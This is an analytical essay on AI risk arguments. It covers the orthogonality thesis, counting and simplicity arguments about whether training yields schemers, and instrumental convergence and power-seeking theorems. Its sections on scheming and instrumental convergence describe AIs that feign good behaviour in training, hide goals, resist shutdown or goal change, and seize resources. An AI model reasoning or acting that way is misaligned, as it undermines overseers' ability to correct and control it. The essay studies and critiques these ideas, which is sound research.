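Häggström has the better case against the charge that the risk argument changes the meaning of "intelligence". An AI could have general intelligence, including the ability to question its final goal, without having any motive to change it, just as most surgeons know how to poison a patient but have no motive to do it. In a summary of *Is Superintelligence Necessarily Moral?*, Dung gives the example of someone who wants their football team to win. That person could come to support the opposing team, but as long as they want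 their own team to win, they have a reason not to.

Häggström's argument also has a weakness, which came up when the biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked him why a superintelligence couldn't rise above its narrow interest in paperclips. Häggström answered that an AI that did so would never have had paperclips as its final goal. Its real goal would have been something like making paperclips until it found something worthier. He later admitted that this answer is a little circular, because it assumes that an AI can have a stable final goal.

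People seem to revise even their deepest goals, and they rarely check first whether the change would serve the old ones. Häggström suggests that this happens because we are confused about what we want. Dung suggests that our real final goals may be basic drives, such as those for food and oxygen, which we don't revise. Neither explanation fits a priest who loses his faith after 20 years. He may have known what he wanted, and it had little to do with basic drives. If an AI's goals were as loosely organized as ours, reflection might change them. But the change wouldn't necessarily be an improvement, since people also convert to worse causes.

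### From paperclips to ethics

Steve Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, tries to explain why reflection would improve an AI's goal. Even "maximize paperclips" is too vague to program, because it doesn't specify whether staples count, or whether a clip counts if it is 20 nanometers long or snaps as soon as anyone uses it. If a paperclip must have some chance of holding paper together, then killing everyone who uses paper is a poor way to make more paperclips. Nobody could answer every such question in advance, so the AI would have to work out the rest of its goal.

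It is hard to see how anything could learn a final goal, because a learner needs a standard for telling better answers from worse ones, and that standard then seems to be the real final goal. Petersen proposes that the standard could be coherence, or how well the AI's beliefs, plans and possible versions of its goal fit together. For example, a goal that both requires and forbids tiny paperclips is incoherent, so the AI has to settle the conflict.

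Coherence doesn't guarantee kindness. The philosopher Allan Gibbard pointed out that a Caligula who wanted as much suffering as possible could be thoroughly coherent. Petersen therefore adds an argument about personal identity, using Derek Parfit's example of a man who doesn't care about pain on future Tuesdays. To work out how such a person would have to live, the philosopher Sharon Street imagined Hortense, who books an operation without anesthetic for a Tuesday to save money. Hortense knows that she will want to cancel when the day comes, so she considers hiring thugs to drag her to the hospital. Her plans set her against her future self, and Petersen concludes that a coherent agent has to cooperate with its future selves.

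It is often unclear what counts as a program's future self, because people can copy the program or combine it with another. According to Petersen, an AI would see no sharp line between its future self and any other agent that carried on its project. It would apply the same thinking to the past and see its goal as a continuation of what its designers wanted. Their goals grew out of other people's, so the AI would try to reconcile everyone's goals. Petersen thinks this is roughly what ethical reasoning is.

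The least convincing step in Petersen's argument is the one back to the designers. An AI could know exactly what its designers wanted without wanting it too. Similarly, many people know that natural selection shaped them to reproduce and still use contraception. Petersen also makes an exception for goals simple enough to program in full, such as making as many copies as possible of an object whose size and composition are specified exactly.

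Petersen puts the chance that superintelligences will automatically be ethical at about 30%. His argument has roughly six steps. If the steps were independent and equally likely, a 30% chance that all six hold would require each to have a probability of about 82%. That seems high for the step about the designers.

### Does knowledge improve people?

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *Why am I not terrified of AI?* (2023), relies on history instead. He accepts that a superintelligence could care only about paperclips, just as a person with an IQ of 180 could care mostly about heroin. But he thinks this combination is strange, and that something would normally have to separate the intelligence from the goals. In his view, education has improved people's goals as well as their ability to achieve them, and it helped end slavery and emancipate women. He argues that if knowledge makes people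 better, we shouldn't assume it would have no such effect on an AI.

Aaronson calls his own position the "Pretty Large Angle Thesis", meaning that intelligence and goals are not quite at right angles. This can be more than a joke, because statisticians can represent two traits as arrows whose angle shows how closely the traits are related. The correlation is the cosine of the angle:

correlation = cos(90°) = 0

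correlation = cos(80°) ≈ 0.17

Aaronson doesn't give a figure, but suppose the angle is 80° and that both intelligence and the goodness of values follow bell curves among AIs. If an AI's intelligence is five standard deviations above average, a level about one in 3.5 million would reach, we should expect its values to be about 0.87 standard deviations above average. They would have about a 19% chance of being worse than average, compared with 50% if the angle were 90°.

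Even a weak link between intelligence and better values could matter a great deal to a forecaster if it held for minds far more intelligent than any we have studied, but nobody knows whether it would. If the average AI gave no weight to human welfare, one with slightly better values might still give it very little.

Aaronson cites the Second World War as evidence, calling it a civilization-scale test of the orthogonality thesis. He argues that most Nazi professors were mediocrities, with the physicists Werner Heisenberg and Pascual Jordan among the few exceptions, while the Allies had Alan Turing, John von Neumann and many others. He thinks the more moral side won partly because its morality attracted smarter people.

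The Second World War was a poor test of whether intelligence leads to better values. Many of the scientists Aaronson lists were Jewish, and the Nazis would have persecuted them whatever they thought of Hitler. The Allies also included Stalin's Soviet Union, which did much of the fighting. Even if the cleverest people did tend to reject Nazism, that would be evidence only about humans, most of whom are born with some capacity for sympathy.

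The end of slavery is better evidence, but knowledge may have changed what people did by showing them how to act on values they already had. Learning that crabs feel pain may lead a cook to stop boiling them alive, but only if the cook already dislikes causing pain. Education might improve an AI in the same way if it already had something like sympathy. Whether it had sympathy would depend on how people had made it, so we couldn't infer that from its intelligence.

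Aaronson also doubts that a powerful AI would pursue a single goal obsessively. ChatGPT doesn't seem to, and later AIs might have partial or changeable goals. If one of those goals were wisdom, he thinks the AI wouldn't make paperclips from people's blood. That may be right, but it assumes that the AI already has a good goal.

By 2025 Aaronson was less sure of his position. In a post titled *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, after the book it discusses, he wrote that he didn't know whether an AI's goals were orthogonal to its abilities in the sense that matters in practice. He was still skeptical of strong forms of the orthogonality thesis, but he had become more worried about AI and wanted governments to be more cautious.

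### Do intelligence and values develop together?

Francis Heylighen's *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, from August 2026, makes a biological argument against separating intelligence from values. An animal that eats a poisonous berry may die, but a bitter taste makes it spit the berry out in time. Heylighen calls mechanisms like taste "vicarious selectors" because they reject harmful options before natural selection eliminates the animal. Eyesight also selects, picking out dangers and opportunities and ignoring most of the background, even though it may seem to deal only in facts. Knowledge and values therefore evolved together.

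Heylighen argues that an AI would need the same combination because it can't consider everything. A chess player has about 30 possible moves at each turn. Over 60 turns, this gives

30⁶⁰ ≈ 4 × 10⁸⁸

possible sequences, more than the number of particles in the universe. For an answer of 500 words, chosen from a vocabulary of 10,000, the number is

10,000⁵⁰⁰ = 10²⁰⁰⁰

No computer could check every possibility. This is a version of the frame problem, the difficulty of working out what is relevant without first examining everything. According to *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, organisms solve it by having many values that direct their attention. Language models solve it by learning from human text which continuations are plausible, and those patterns contain human norms as well as facts. On this view, a mind with a single rigid goal and no other values could not narrow down the possibilities.

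The frame problem shows that an intelligent agent needs shortcuts for deciding what to consider, but those shortcuts don't have to be humane. AlphaZero became superhuman at chess without examining 10⁸⁸ sequences of moves. It learned to focus on the moves that helped it win. Similar training in suicide chess, where players try to lose their pieces, would presumably have taught it to focus on moves that helped it lose them. An AI that made paperclips could likewise learn to pay attention to steel prices and ignore birdsong.

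Even if intelligence and values develop together, the values may not be good for anyone else. For example, a cat's hearing and its interest in mice evolved together, and both help it hunt mice. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* itself says that natural selection promotes selfishness, but predicts that AI will be different because people select AI systems for being useful. This prediction is based on how people choose and train AIs, so it could be correct even if intelligence had no tendency to improve values.

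The philosopher Peter Railton, whose hypothesis Dung discusses, suggests that learning to respond to evidence and learning to respond to morally important features of a situation may depend on each other. Some of the evidence for this comes from cognitive deficits in psychopaths. If Railton is right, it might be difficult to remove an AI's moral sensitivity without also damaging its ability to solve problems.

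Moral sensitivity doesn't have to come with good intentions, though. A con artist has to notice that someone is lonely in order to exploit it. Similarly, *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* reports that language models seem to get better at moral reasoning as their general reasoning improves, but good answers to moral dilemmas show only that a model can tell what people would consider right, not that it will do what is right when it could gain by doing otherwise.

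Dung thinks that to undermine the orthogonality thesis, a critic would have to show that an agent needs particular goals to have or learn particular abilities. This doesn't seem to be true in video games, where reinforcement learning can make a system excellent at raising almost any score, even a pointless one. Dung leaves open whether the same holds for the wide range of real tasks a superintelligence could do. Researchers could look for a link between goals and abilities by training otherwise similar models towards different values and checking whether the models with worse values learned more slowly or ended up less capable.

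### If the critics are right

If every superintelligence adopted the true morality, a forecaster would need to know ethics more than computer science. A forecaster who was certain of this convergence but gave each of four moral theories a 25% chance of being true would have to give the same odds to the AI adopting each one. Someone who knew which theory was true could predict the AI's final goal exactly, even without knowing who had built it.

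The true morality might not favor human beings. Häggström cites Bostrom's example of a morality in which the right thing to do is whatever produces the most pleasure. A superintelligence that acted on this would want to turn matter into hedonium, the arrangement that yields the most pleasure per kilogram per second. Human brains are very unlikely to be that arrangement, so the AI would have a moral reason to replace us.

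Bostrom considers a compromise for the case where people can still choose the AI's values. The AI would leave the Milky Way to us and convert the rest of the accessible universe into hedonium, matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible. By his count, a hundred billion galaxies would still be converted, so sparing ours would reduce the total pleasure by about one part in a hundred billion. But an AI committed to the greatest possible pleasure would have no moral reason to accept even that loss.

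Müller and Cannon say there are some arguments that human extinction would be ethically best, although they don't advocate this view. They suggest that if it were best, we should probably not call it a risk. This is an odd use of the word, because a patient who agrees that a surgeon should save five other people first is still at risk of dying.

The true morality might not be pacifist. It might allow force to prevent a massacre, in which case a morally perfect AI might sometimes use force. If it forbids all violence, the AI would have to find another way to stop the massacre or let it happen. Philosophers have not settled which is right, so we couldn't predict what the AI would do just from knowing that it would converge on the true morality.

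Smaller disagreements could also be unwelcome. The University of Cambridge's *Living with artificial intelligence* points out that machines with better morals than ours might discourage lapses we now take for granted, such as favoring our own group. Many people would object to an AI that stopped them from giving a job to a cousin, however good its reasons were.

An AI's values may also have more than one possible resting place. Häggström, developing a suggestion from Stuart Armstrong, pictures an AI's final goal moving through the space of possible goals as the AI reflects. The goal could come to rest almost anywhere if the orthogonality thesis is right, but in only one place if moral convergence is complete. Between these extremes, there might be several resting places, each of which attracts the goals that start near it. Two AIs that are equally intelligent and reflect equally well could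 then end up with very different values because they started with different ones. To predict where either would end up, a forecaster would need to know the possible resting places and the goal that the AI's training had given it.

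## Whether most possible goals being inhuman makes an inhuman goal likely

If an AI's intelligence doesn't reveal its goal, a forecaster might try counting the possible goals. *The problem* (2025), an introduction to AI risk from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argues that most goals a superintelligence could have would be very bad for people. It could want to fill the galaxy with paperclips, staples or any of a vast number of other objects, and very few possible goals have anything to do with human welfare. One might conclude that a superintelligence probably won't care about us.

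The argument that an AI will probably have an inhuman goal because most possible goals are inhuman is a counting argument. If a lottery sells a million tickets and only one wins, you can infer from the count that your ticket will almost certainly lose, because the draw gives every ticket the same chance. An AI's goal isn't chosen by such a draw, so the counting argument relies instead on the principle of indifference, which holds that if you have no reason to think one possibility more likely than another, you should give them equal probabilities.

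### Why humane goals seem rare

Yudkowsky argues that human values are complex, meaning that no short description captures them, and fragile, meaning that leaving out a small part could lose most of what makes a future worth having. In one of his examples, an AI with every human value except a dislike of repetition might find the best experience anyone could have and replay it forever. The Alignment Forum's *Squiggle Maximizer*, an entry about AIs that maximize something worthless, adds that human values are unlikely to arise spontaneously when a general process searches for effective minds.

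The claim that human values are complex is separate from the claim that they are fragile. If human values were complex but not fragile, an AI could get many details wrong and still bring about a good future, just as a translator can get a few words of a recipe wrong without spoiling the dinner.

Fragility is the easier of the two to doubt. People disagree about religion, family and art, yet few of them think that a world run on their neighbor's values would be worthless. Yudkowsky could answer that neighbors share nearly everything that matters, including boredom, so they never find out how much depends on what they share. The harm from an error also depends on how much power the AI has. According to MIRI's *The Problem*, many goals are safe for a weak AI but dangerous for one that can carry them to extremes. An office assistant that doesn't value privacy is a nuisance that people can correct,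 but a superintelligence that doesn't value it might abolish privacy everywhere.

Even if Yudkowsky is right that humane goals are a tiny fraction of the possible ones, we can't say how likely an AI is to have a humane goal, because the principle of indifference gives different answers depending on how we divide up the possibilities.

### Half, a fifth or almost nothing

An AI's values are either humane or not. If we treat these as equally likely, the chance of humane values is 1/2. If we instead distinguish five equally likely cases (humane, pacifist, indifferent or hostile values, or no terminal goal), the chance is 1/5.

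Counting utility functions can make the chance of a humane goal almost zero. Suppose the world could turn out in a billion ways, ten of which include flourishing people. A utility function picked at random is equally likely to rank any of them first, so the chance that the top-ranked outcome includes flourishing people is one in 100 million. There are vastly more than a billion ways to arrange the matter in a galaxy, and people could live in very few of them.

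Even utility functions don't have to give a tiny number. Imagine each one as a list of a million kinds of thing, with a yes or a no beside each to show whether the AI values it. Exactly half of all such lists have a yes beside human welfare. (This isn't very comforting, because a typical AI of this kind would also value about half a million other things, and might prefer to use our matter for those.)

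*The problem* calls it a fallacy to conclude that good outcomes are as likely as bad ones just because we don't know what a superintelligence would do. That's right, but our ignorance doesn't justify giving good outcomes a probability of almost zero either.

*Counting arguments in AI safety*, a forum post from May 2026, illustrates this old difficulty in probability theory with Bertrand's paradox. A triangle with three equal sides is drawn inside a circle, with its corners on the edge, and a straight line is then drawn across the circle at random. The problem is to find the probability that the line is longer than a side of the triangle.

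- If you pick two random points on the edge and join them, the chance is 1/3.
- If you pick a random point along a radius and draw the line through it at right angles to the radius, the chance is 1/2.
- If you pick a random point inside the circle to be the middle of the line, the chance is 1/4.

Each method treats something as equally likely, and none is the correct one, so the question has no answer until somebody specifies how to draw the line. The post argues that the chance that a "random" AI is friendly is likewise undefined until somebody specifies the process that produces the AI.

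A commenter replied that humane goals would be rare under almost any way of dividing up the possibilities, unless someone built a preference for them into the division. The post's author answered that this is another counting argument, applied to the ways of dividing up the possibilities, and gave an example from biology. Most DNA sequences that would produce something at least as intelligent as a mouse would produce blobs of brain, and hardly any would produce something with legs. But plenty of intelligent animals have legs, because natural selection favored legs. Nobody yet knows how hard it is to set up a process that favors AIs that spare us.

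In *Counting Arguments and AI*, Gyges compares these arguments to one popular with creationists, who count the possible proteins, note that hardly any work, and conclude that the working ones couldn't have arisen naturally. The creationists' mistake is to treat evolution as a random draw. Training isn't a random draw either, so a better counting argument would count only the AIs that training could produce.

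### Counting what survives training

Carlsmith's *Scheming AIs* (2023) sets out an argument of this kind. A schemer is an AI that behaves well in training only to gain power later, which it will use for some other goal. Suppose developers reward an AI for collecting gold coins. An AI that wants gold coins will do well, and so will one that wants a high score. But an AI that wants paperclips, staples, or almost anything else in the long run might also collect coins, to stop the developers from changing its goal before it can escape. Many more goals would lead to scheming than to honest coin collecting, so, other things being equal, we should expect training to produce a schemer.

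Carlsmith calls this the strict counting argument and doesn't rely on it, because other things may not be equal. Very few arrangements of car parts make a working car, but factories build cars every day. Suppose there are 2¹⁰⁰ schemers' goals for every other goal. If each step of training can halve the number of remaining goals, 100 extra steps could remove this advantage, and a large training run may have more than a million steps. But this works only if something in training favors honest AIs, because a step that treats them and schemers alike leaves the ratio between them unchanged. Carlsmith thinks the extra reasoning that scheming requires might put schemers at such a disadvantage.

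Carlsmith is persuaded by a looser version, which he calls the hazy counting argument and admits is "unprincipled and informal". He argues that there seem to be many ways for a model to end up as a schemer and still score well, so without a strong reason to think training won't produce one, we should take the possibility seriously. The number of goals matters, but it doesn't translate directly into a probability. A model could also, in principle, play along in training because it wants the laboratory's staff to get pay rises, but Carlsmith gives this much less weight because only one rather odd goal would lead to it.

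### An argument that proves too much

Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope's *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024) argues against both versions with a parody. A neural network can do well on its training examples by learning the general rule or by memorizing the answers. Learning the rule determines what the network does with new examples, but a network that has memorized the answers could do anything with them. By this reasoning, far more of the possible networks memorize than learn the rule, so training should nearly always produce one that memorizes.

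Belrose and Pope work this out for a network that learned to add numbers of up to four digits. There are 100 million such problems and 19,999 possible answers to each. The network trained on 992 of the problems, so the number of ways to get those right and answer the rest somehow is

19,999¹⁰⁰,⁰⁰⁰,⁰⁰⁰ ⁻ ⁹⁹² ≈ 10⁴³⁰,⁰⁹⁶,⁵⁶¹

The share of these that also get at least half of the other problems right is too small for ordinary mathematical software to calculate. If training had picked one at random, the network would have had virtually no chance of learning to add, but it did learn.

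Networks can represent the bad solutions, though a defender of counting might suspect otherwise. By deliberately rewarding failure on other examples, Tom Goldstein and colleagues found networks that were nearly perfect on their training examples and no better than chance on new ones. Ordinary training produced a network that got 98.5% of the new examples right, even though many of the bad networks were close by.

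Belrose and Pope blame the principle of indifference. The philosopher Michael Huemer offers one way to rescue it, which is to apply it only to the quantity that explains the others. Suppose a factory makes cubes with sides of up to 2 centimeters. If every length is equally likely, half the cubes have sides shorter than 1 centimeter. If every volume up to 8 cubic centimeters is equally likely, only an eighth do. Under Huemer's rule, if a machine sets the length and the length determines the volume, we should treat the lengths as equally likely.

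The process that produces an AI determines its goal, much as the length of a cube's sides determines its volume. Applying Huemer's rule directly to goals would make sense if an AI had a component that stored its goal and controlled everything else it did. Belrose and Pope think that real networks learn a large collection of habits, which people may later describe as a goal. Even a goal written into a system might not explain the system's behavior. They imagine a hospital program in which a language model proposes plans for an operation and a second component picks the plan that looks least likely to lead to a lawsuit. Given enough proposals, the program might pick one in which the staff clean the room constantly and never operate. They don't expect it to blackmail the hospital into canceling all surgery. That seems right if the second component only compares plans with past cases, but an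 AI that could foresee the effects of blackmail might choose it.

The essay concludes that the chance of scheming arising spontaneously is "perhaps 0.1% or less". Its title says that counting provides no evidence, by which Belrose meant negligible evidence.

The 0.1% figure is much harder to justify than the parody. Refuting one argument for a claim doesn't make the claim nearly certain to be false, and Carlsmith points out in his reply that the essay leaves out some of the main arguments for expecting schemers. One of these is about which small changes to the goal a model already has partway through training would improve the model's score.

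### What the parody leaves standing

Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher who has made counting arguments of his own, replied that the essay didn't rebut his position. Belrose and Pope had counted functions, meaning complete sets of answers, but he thought they should have counted the programs that produce those answers. The two counts can differ because many different programs can compute the same function.

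Suppose a computer has 1,000 bits of memory. A program that continues a straight line takes up 50 bits, and the other 950 can hold anything without affecting the result, so there are 2⁹⁵⁰ ways to fill the memory and get a straight line. A program that stores every training example separately takes up 600 bits, which leaves 400 free and gives 2⁴⁰⁰ ways. The straight line can therefore be produced in 2⁵⁵⁰ times as many ways. By this count the general rule wins easily, as it does in practice.

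So the parody refutes the claim that training picks at random from all the functions that fit the data, but not a counting argument that gives simple possibilities more weight. One of the essay's authors replied that there was no reason to expect reasoning about idealized computers to apply to neural networks. That objection is fair and also applies to the arithmetic about goals below.

Memorizers also fail as soon as they meet a new problem, so developers notice and fix them, whereas a schemer keeps giving right answers until it has something to gain by giving a wrong one. Steven Byrnes, another safety researcher, points out in a comment on the essay that a scheming AI can give good answers in training whatever its goal. The success of neural networks at addition is therefore little evidence of how often training would produce a competent schemer. Byrnes accepts that if such scheming is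 ruled out for other reasons, counting provides negligible evidence of doom.

### Weighing goals by their simplicity

If you write a program by tossing a coin for every bit, any particular program of *K* bits has a chance of 2⁻ᴷ. Being indifferent about each bit therefore leads to a strong preference for short programs. AIXI weighs its theories of the world in the same way. Applied to goals, the rule is

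weight of a goal ∝ 2⁻ᴷ

where *K* is the number of bits needed to specify the goal. Each extra bit halves the weight.

An example with invented numbers shows how much depends on *K*. Suppose humane values are as complex as Yudkowsky says, so specifying them from scratch takes 1,000 bits. Their weight is then 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, or about one in 10³⁰¹. If specifying "as much hydrogen as possible" takes 30 bits, that goal gets 2⁹⁷⁰ times as much weight. An AI that started with no concepts would almost never end up humane by chance.

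But an AI trained on human text already represents a great many human concepts. It doesn't need a second description of human welfare in order to pursue it, only something that points to the description it has. In the same way, you can order a complicated dish from a menu by giving its number. Suppose it takes 20 bits to point to humane values and 18 bits to point to "what raters approve", the raters being the people who score the AI's answers. The ratio of their weights is

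2⁻¹⁸ / 2⁻²⁰ = 2² = 4

If these were the only two candidates, the AI would have an 80% chance of pursuing approval and a 20% chance of being humane.

This is a big concession to optimists. Once an AI has the concept of human values, most of their complexity no longer makes them a less likely goal. That complexity was the reason for thinking an AI would almost never end up with them. The remaining disadvantage is two bits, a factor of four, which a little evidence could reverse. If training included examples that made humane values eight times as likely relative to approval, humane values would be ahead by two to one.

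The example also gives pessimists some support, because the wrong goal, approval, is still ahead and training might increase its lead. Whenever raters approve a flattering answer that does the user no good, the score fits the goal of approval better than humane values. If each of ten such mistakes halved the relative weight of humane values, approval would be ahead by 4,096 to one.

The example also leaves out every other goal. There are about a million (2²⁰) different 20-bit pointers. If each pointed to a different possible goal, every one of those goals would have the same weight as humane values, and the chance of humane values before training would be at most about one in a million. Training would then have to rule out the rest. It could quickly eliminate goals that led to bad answers, such as an open preference for hydrogen over helping the user. It would have more trouble eliminating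 the same preference in an AI that hid it. The counting argument therefore still has some force for hidden goals, depending on whether the AI is able and inclined to scheme.

### What neural networks find simple

In *Simplicity arguments for scheming*, Carlsmith doubts that simplicity gives schemers much of an advantage. Suppose a model has 2⁵⁰ concepts, about a thousand trillion. A 50-bit label is enough to pick out any one of them. If each bit takes one parameter (one adjustable number in the network), choosing the simplest possible goal over an average one saves at most 50 parameters, which is one part in 20 billion for a model with a trillion parameters.

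If each bit halves a goal's weight, the same 50 bits would change the weight by a factor of about 10¹⁵. The two results differ because simplicity plays a different role in each calculation. The 50-bit difference is trivial if a simple goal helps only by freeing parameters for other work, but it could be decisive if training favors simple solutions for their own sake.

Some evidence suggests that training does favor them. Carlsmith cites work by Chris Mingard, who found that networks with randomly chosen parameters are more likely to compute simple functions than complicated ones, even before training starts. Belrose and Pope add that networks tend to learn functions whose output changes only a little when the input does. They count this as evidence against scheming, because a schemer would have to change its behavior dramatically when it noticed a subtle sign that it could escape. They also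 argue that deep networks work like collections of shallower ones, which would be poorly suited to the long chains of reasoning that scheming seems to need. This second argument is weaker for models that write out their reasoning before answering, because they can use the text to carry an argument from one step to the next.

All this evidence concerns simple functions, and nobody knows how to turn it into a ranking of goals. The length of a description depends on the language. In a language with a one-letter word for human welfare and no word for hydrogen, humane values would be the simpler goal. So choosing a language raises the same problem as choosing how to divide up the possibilities. Defining simple goals as the ones training is likely to produce would avoid the problem, but then we couldn't use simplicity to predict which goals training will produce.

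Carlsmith also points out that if simplicity alone determined an AI's goals, and "maximize hydrogen" happened to be the simplest long-term goal, we should expect an AI to have that goal even if its training had been entirely about gold coins. Carlsmith is skeptical of this, and it does seem unlikely. Perhaps concepts that come up often in training are easier to turn into goals. If so, the goal the developers intended should also be easy for the AI to acquire, since the training was about that goal.

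If so, goals close to the intended one matter much more than the trillions of others. An AI that learned to want round gold things might need only a small correction to want gold coins. But Carlsmith notes that it might need an equally small change to want round gold things for all time, which could give it a reason to scheme. There may be many nearby goals that would give an AI a reason to scheme and only a few that its developers intended, so a schemer could still be the more likely result.

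## Predicting behavior when the final goal is unknown

You can predict that most people in a ticket queue will buy a ticket, even if you don't know where any of them is going. If some means are useful for almost any goal, we could similarly predict some of an AI's behavior without knowing its final goal.

In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that an AI with a harmless goal could still do harm. He expected almost all advanced systems to protect their utility functions, defend themselves, acquire resources and use them efficiently, unless their designers took care to prevent it. He called these tendencies drives, a word Bostrom finds unhelpful because it suggests an inner urge. Nobody has a drive to fill in tax returns, for example, but most people do it because trouble with the tax office would get in the way of nearly everything else they want.

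Bostrom's version, the instrumental convergence thesis, holds that many intelligent agents will probably pursue certain means because these would help with a wide range of final goals in many circumstances. He expects the thesis to be most useful for predicting very intelligent agents, because they are the most likely to notice what would help them.

### Four means to almost any end

Take an arbitrary long-term goal, such as having as many oak trees as possible alive in 100 years. Suppose an AI with this goal expects 10,000 oaks if it keeps running and 2,000 if it doesn't. A 5% chance that someone will switch it off then costs it

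0.05 × (10,000 − 2,000) = 400 oaks

so it has a reason to remove that chance if it can do so for fewer than 400 oaks. It needn't fear death or enjoy being alive. It needn't even care about this particular copy of itself, because another copy would plant just as many trees. The LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* describes an extreme case, in which the weaker of two AIs with the same goal destroys itself to leave the stronger one in charge.

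Changing the AI's goal could be worse than switching it off. If someone made it want timber instead, it would use all its skill to fell oaks. It therefore has a reason to keep its present goal, and Bostrom thinks this reason is even more basic than survival for software that can copy itself. (He allows for exceptions, and Southan, Ward and Semler's *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (2025) rejects the inference altogether.)

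The AI also has a reason to improve itself, since better forecasts of drought and disease would save trees. This applies only to improvements whose benefits outweigh the resources they use. Bostrom's example is the sea squirt, whose larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently and then digests part of its own brain.

Finally, more land, water, money and computers could help the AI reach its goal. Bostrom argues that an AI with advanced technology may never have enough. Even an AI that cared only about the oaks in one valley could use matter from other solar systems to build defenses for the valley and computers to plan the planting. If it could build a probe that copied itself, it would need to launch only one to reach those systems.

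All four arguments apply equally whether the AI's goal is to make paperclips or cure patients. They require the goal to extend some way into the future. They show only that the AI has a reason to pursue each means, and other reasons could outweigh it.

### Three chances in four

In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) tried to express the idea mathematically. They model an agent in a world with a finite number of states. In each state the agent takes an action, which leads to another state, and a reward function gives every state a number. An optimal policy is a way of choosing actions that earns as much reward as possible.

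In a small example of this reasoning, an AI can press a red button or a blue one. The red button takes it to state A, where it stays forever. The blue button takes it to a junction, where it can choose B, C or D and stay there forever. The AI is patient, so the reward for passing through the junction once makes no difference. We don't know what it wants, so we draw the rewards for the four end states independently from the same distribution, in which ties practically never happen.

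Each end state then has a 1/4 chance of having the highest reward. The red button is best only if that state is A, and the blue button is best if it is B, C or D:

P(red is best) = 1/4

P(blue is best) = 1/4 + 1/4 + 1/4 = 3/4

If the blue button led to a choice among 99 states, it would be best with probability 99/100.

The theorems of Turner and colleagues don't require the rewards to be drawn independently. Any four different rewards, such as 10, 7, 3 and 0, can be distributed among the four states in 24 ways. The largest goes to A in six of these and to B, C or D in the other 18, so the blue button is best in three quarters of the arrangements whatever the numbers are. Turner and colleagues prove, for a broad class of environments, that at least as many arrangements favor the side with more options as favor the other side.

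If A is the state of being switched off, this becomes an argument about survival. In the video game *Pac-Man*, dying leads to a single "game over" state, while staying alive leaves thousands of others within reach. For most reward functions, an agent that maximizes its average reward over the long run should therefore avoid immediate death, even though most of those functions look nothing like the game's real scoring system.

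Turner and colleagues also define power, as roughly how well an agent could do from a given state, averaged over the reward functions it might have:

power of *s* = ((1 − γ) / γ) × average of [*V*\*(*s*) − *R*(*s*)]

Here *V*\*(*s*) is the most reward the agent could collect starting from state *s*, with each later step counting γ times as much as the step before, where γ is between 0 and 1. *R*(*s*) is the reward for being in *s* already, which the agent can no longer affect. The fraction at the front turns a total into an average per step. If the rewards in the button example are equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, the power of A is 0.5 and the power of the junction is 0.75, which is the average of the best of three draws. (It is a coincidence that this is also the probability that the blue button is best.)

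Gaining power is not always the best move, though. Turner's doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), includes a case in which one action leads to a power of 3/4 and another to 2/3, yet the first action is best for only a third of random reward functions. A choice between two shops can produce the same numbers. Suppose a café sells tea and cake, and a supermarket slightly farther away sells tea, cake and bread. The supermarket offers more options, but if you are equally likely to want any of the three items most, the café has your favorite two times out of three and is a shorter walk.

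### What the theorems assume

The theorems are about agents that follow an optimal policy in a finite world. Trained systems rarely follow an optimal policy in complicated environments. Turner and colleagues expect their main conclusions to carry over to such systems but haven't proved this.

The AI also has to care about the future. If it cares only about the next state, it compares only A and the junction. These are equally likely to have the higher reward, so the blue button's chance of being best falls from 3/4 to 1/2.

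Counting every arrangement of the rewards equally is the assumption that matters most to a forecaster. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, so we are not completely ignorant about the rewards. Suppose the designers want the AI to value shutting down on request above everything else, and they succeed 90% of the time. The red button is then best in at least 90% of cases, however many states the blue button leads to.

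Turner and colleagues conjecture that optimal policies tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents. This conjecture goes beyond what they proved, and it is the part of their work that would worry people most.

### From useful to catastrophic

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2026) says that arguments about power-seeking often conflate three claims. The weakest is that power would help agents with many different goals. A stronger claim is that such agents are likely to pursue power. The strongest is that they are likely to pursue so much power that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose control of its future. He says that money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, other people's welfare and the rule of law.

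Thorstad argues that the theorems don't support the strongest claim. As Turner and colleagues use the term, an agent gains power whenever it becomes better placed to achieve its goals. An AI could seek that kind of power to benefit humanity or save the whales.

His cleverest objection involves an imaginary place called Dreamland. Suppose we replace the state of being switched off with a large network of harmless states in which the AI counts sheep. It can move freely between these states but never leave the network. In the button example, we could put 97 sheep-counting states behind the red button and leave three other states behind the blue one. If the rewards are random, the red button is now best with probability 97/100. By the original reasoning, most AIs would choose to count sheep forever, and we could make them safe just by telling them about Dreamland.

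A defender could reply that no sensible AI would care whether it was counting its 41st sheep or its 42nd. That's surely right, but it means giving up the assumption that every state is equally likely to be the best one, which the figure of 3/4 depended on. The defender could say instead that an AI that stays switched on can affect the outside world, and that most goals worth worrying about concern the outside world. This is a better argument for expecting AIs to resist shutdown, but it assumes something about what AIs want, so it doesn't apply when the goal is completely unknown.

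Thorstad also doubts that we can learn much about an agent by rearranging its values. He values helping an old lady across the road at 1 and robbing her at −100. If the two values were swapped, he would prefer to rob her. If we add blackmail and murder to the list, three quarters of the possible arrangements give a crime the highest value, but adding them doesn't make Thorstad any more likely to be a criminal. His upbringing didn't assign his values at random, and an AI's training might not either, so counting possible goals has the same problem.

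Turner and colleagues could accept much of this, because they say their results describe what to expect without prior information. The theorems are useful because they show how much our predictions depend on that information. In the button example, we need some reason to think that A is more likely than the other states to be what the AI wants most.

### Which biases survive

In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow grants Bostrom's supporters the assumption that an AI's desires are random. He imagines a perfectly rational superintelligence, Sia. If Sia makes a single choice between two acts and no further choices follow, she is equally likely to prefer either one, whatever they are. For example, she is as likely to prefer leaving a power station alone as seizing it.

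This is consistent with the button example. The blue button is more likely to be better because the AI can choose among B, C and D afterwards. If one of the three were picked at random instead, and the reward distribution were symmetrical, each button would be better half the time.

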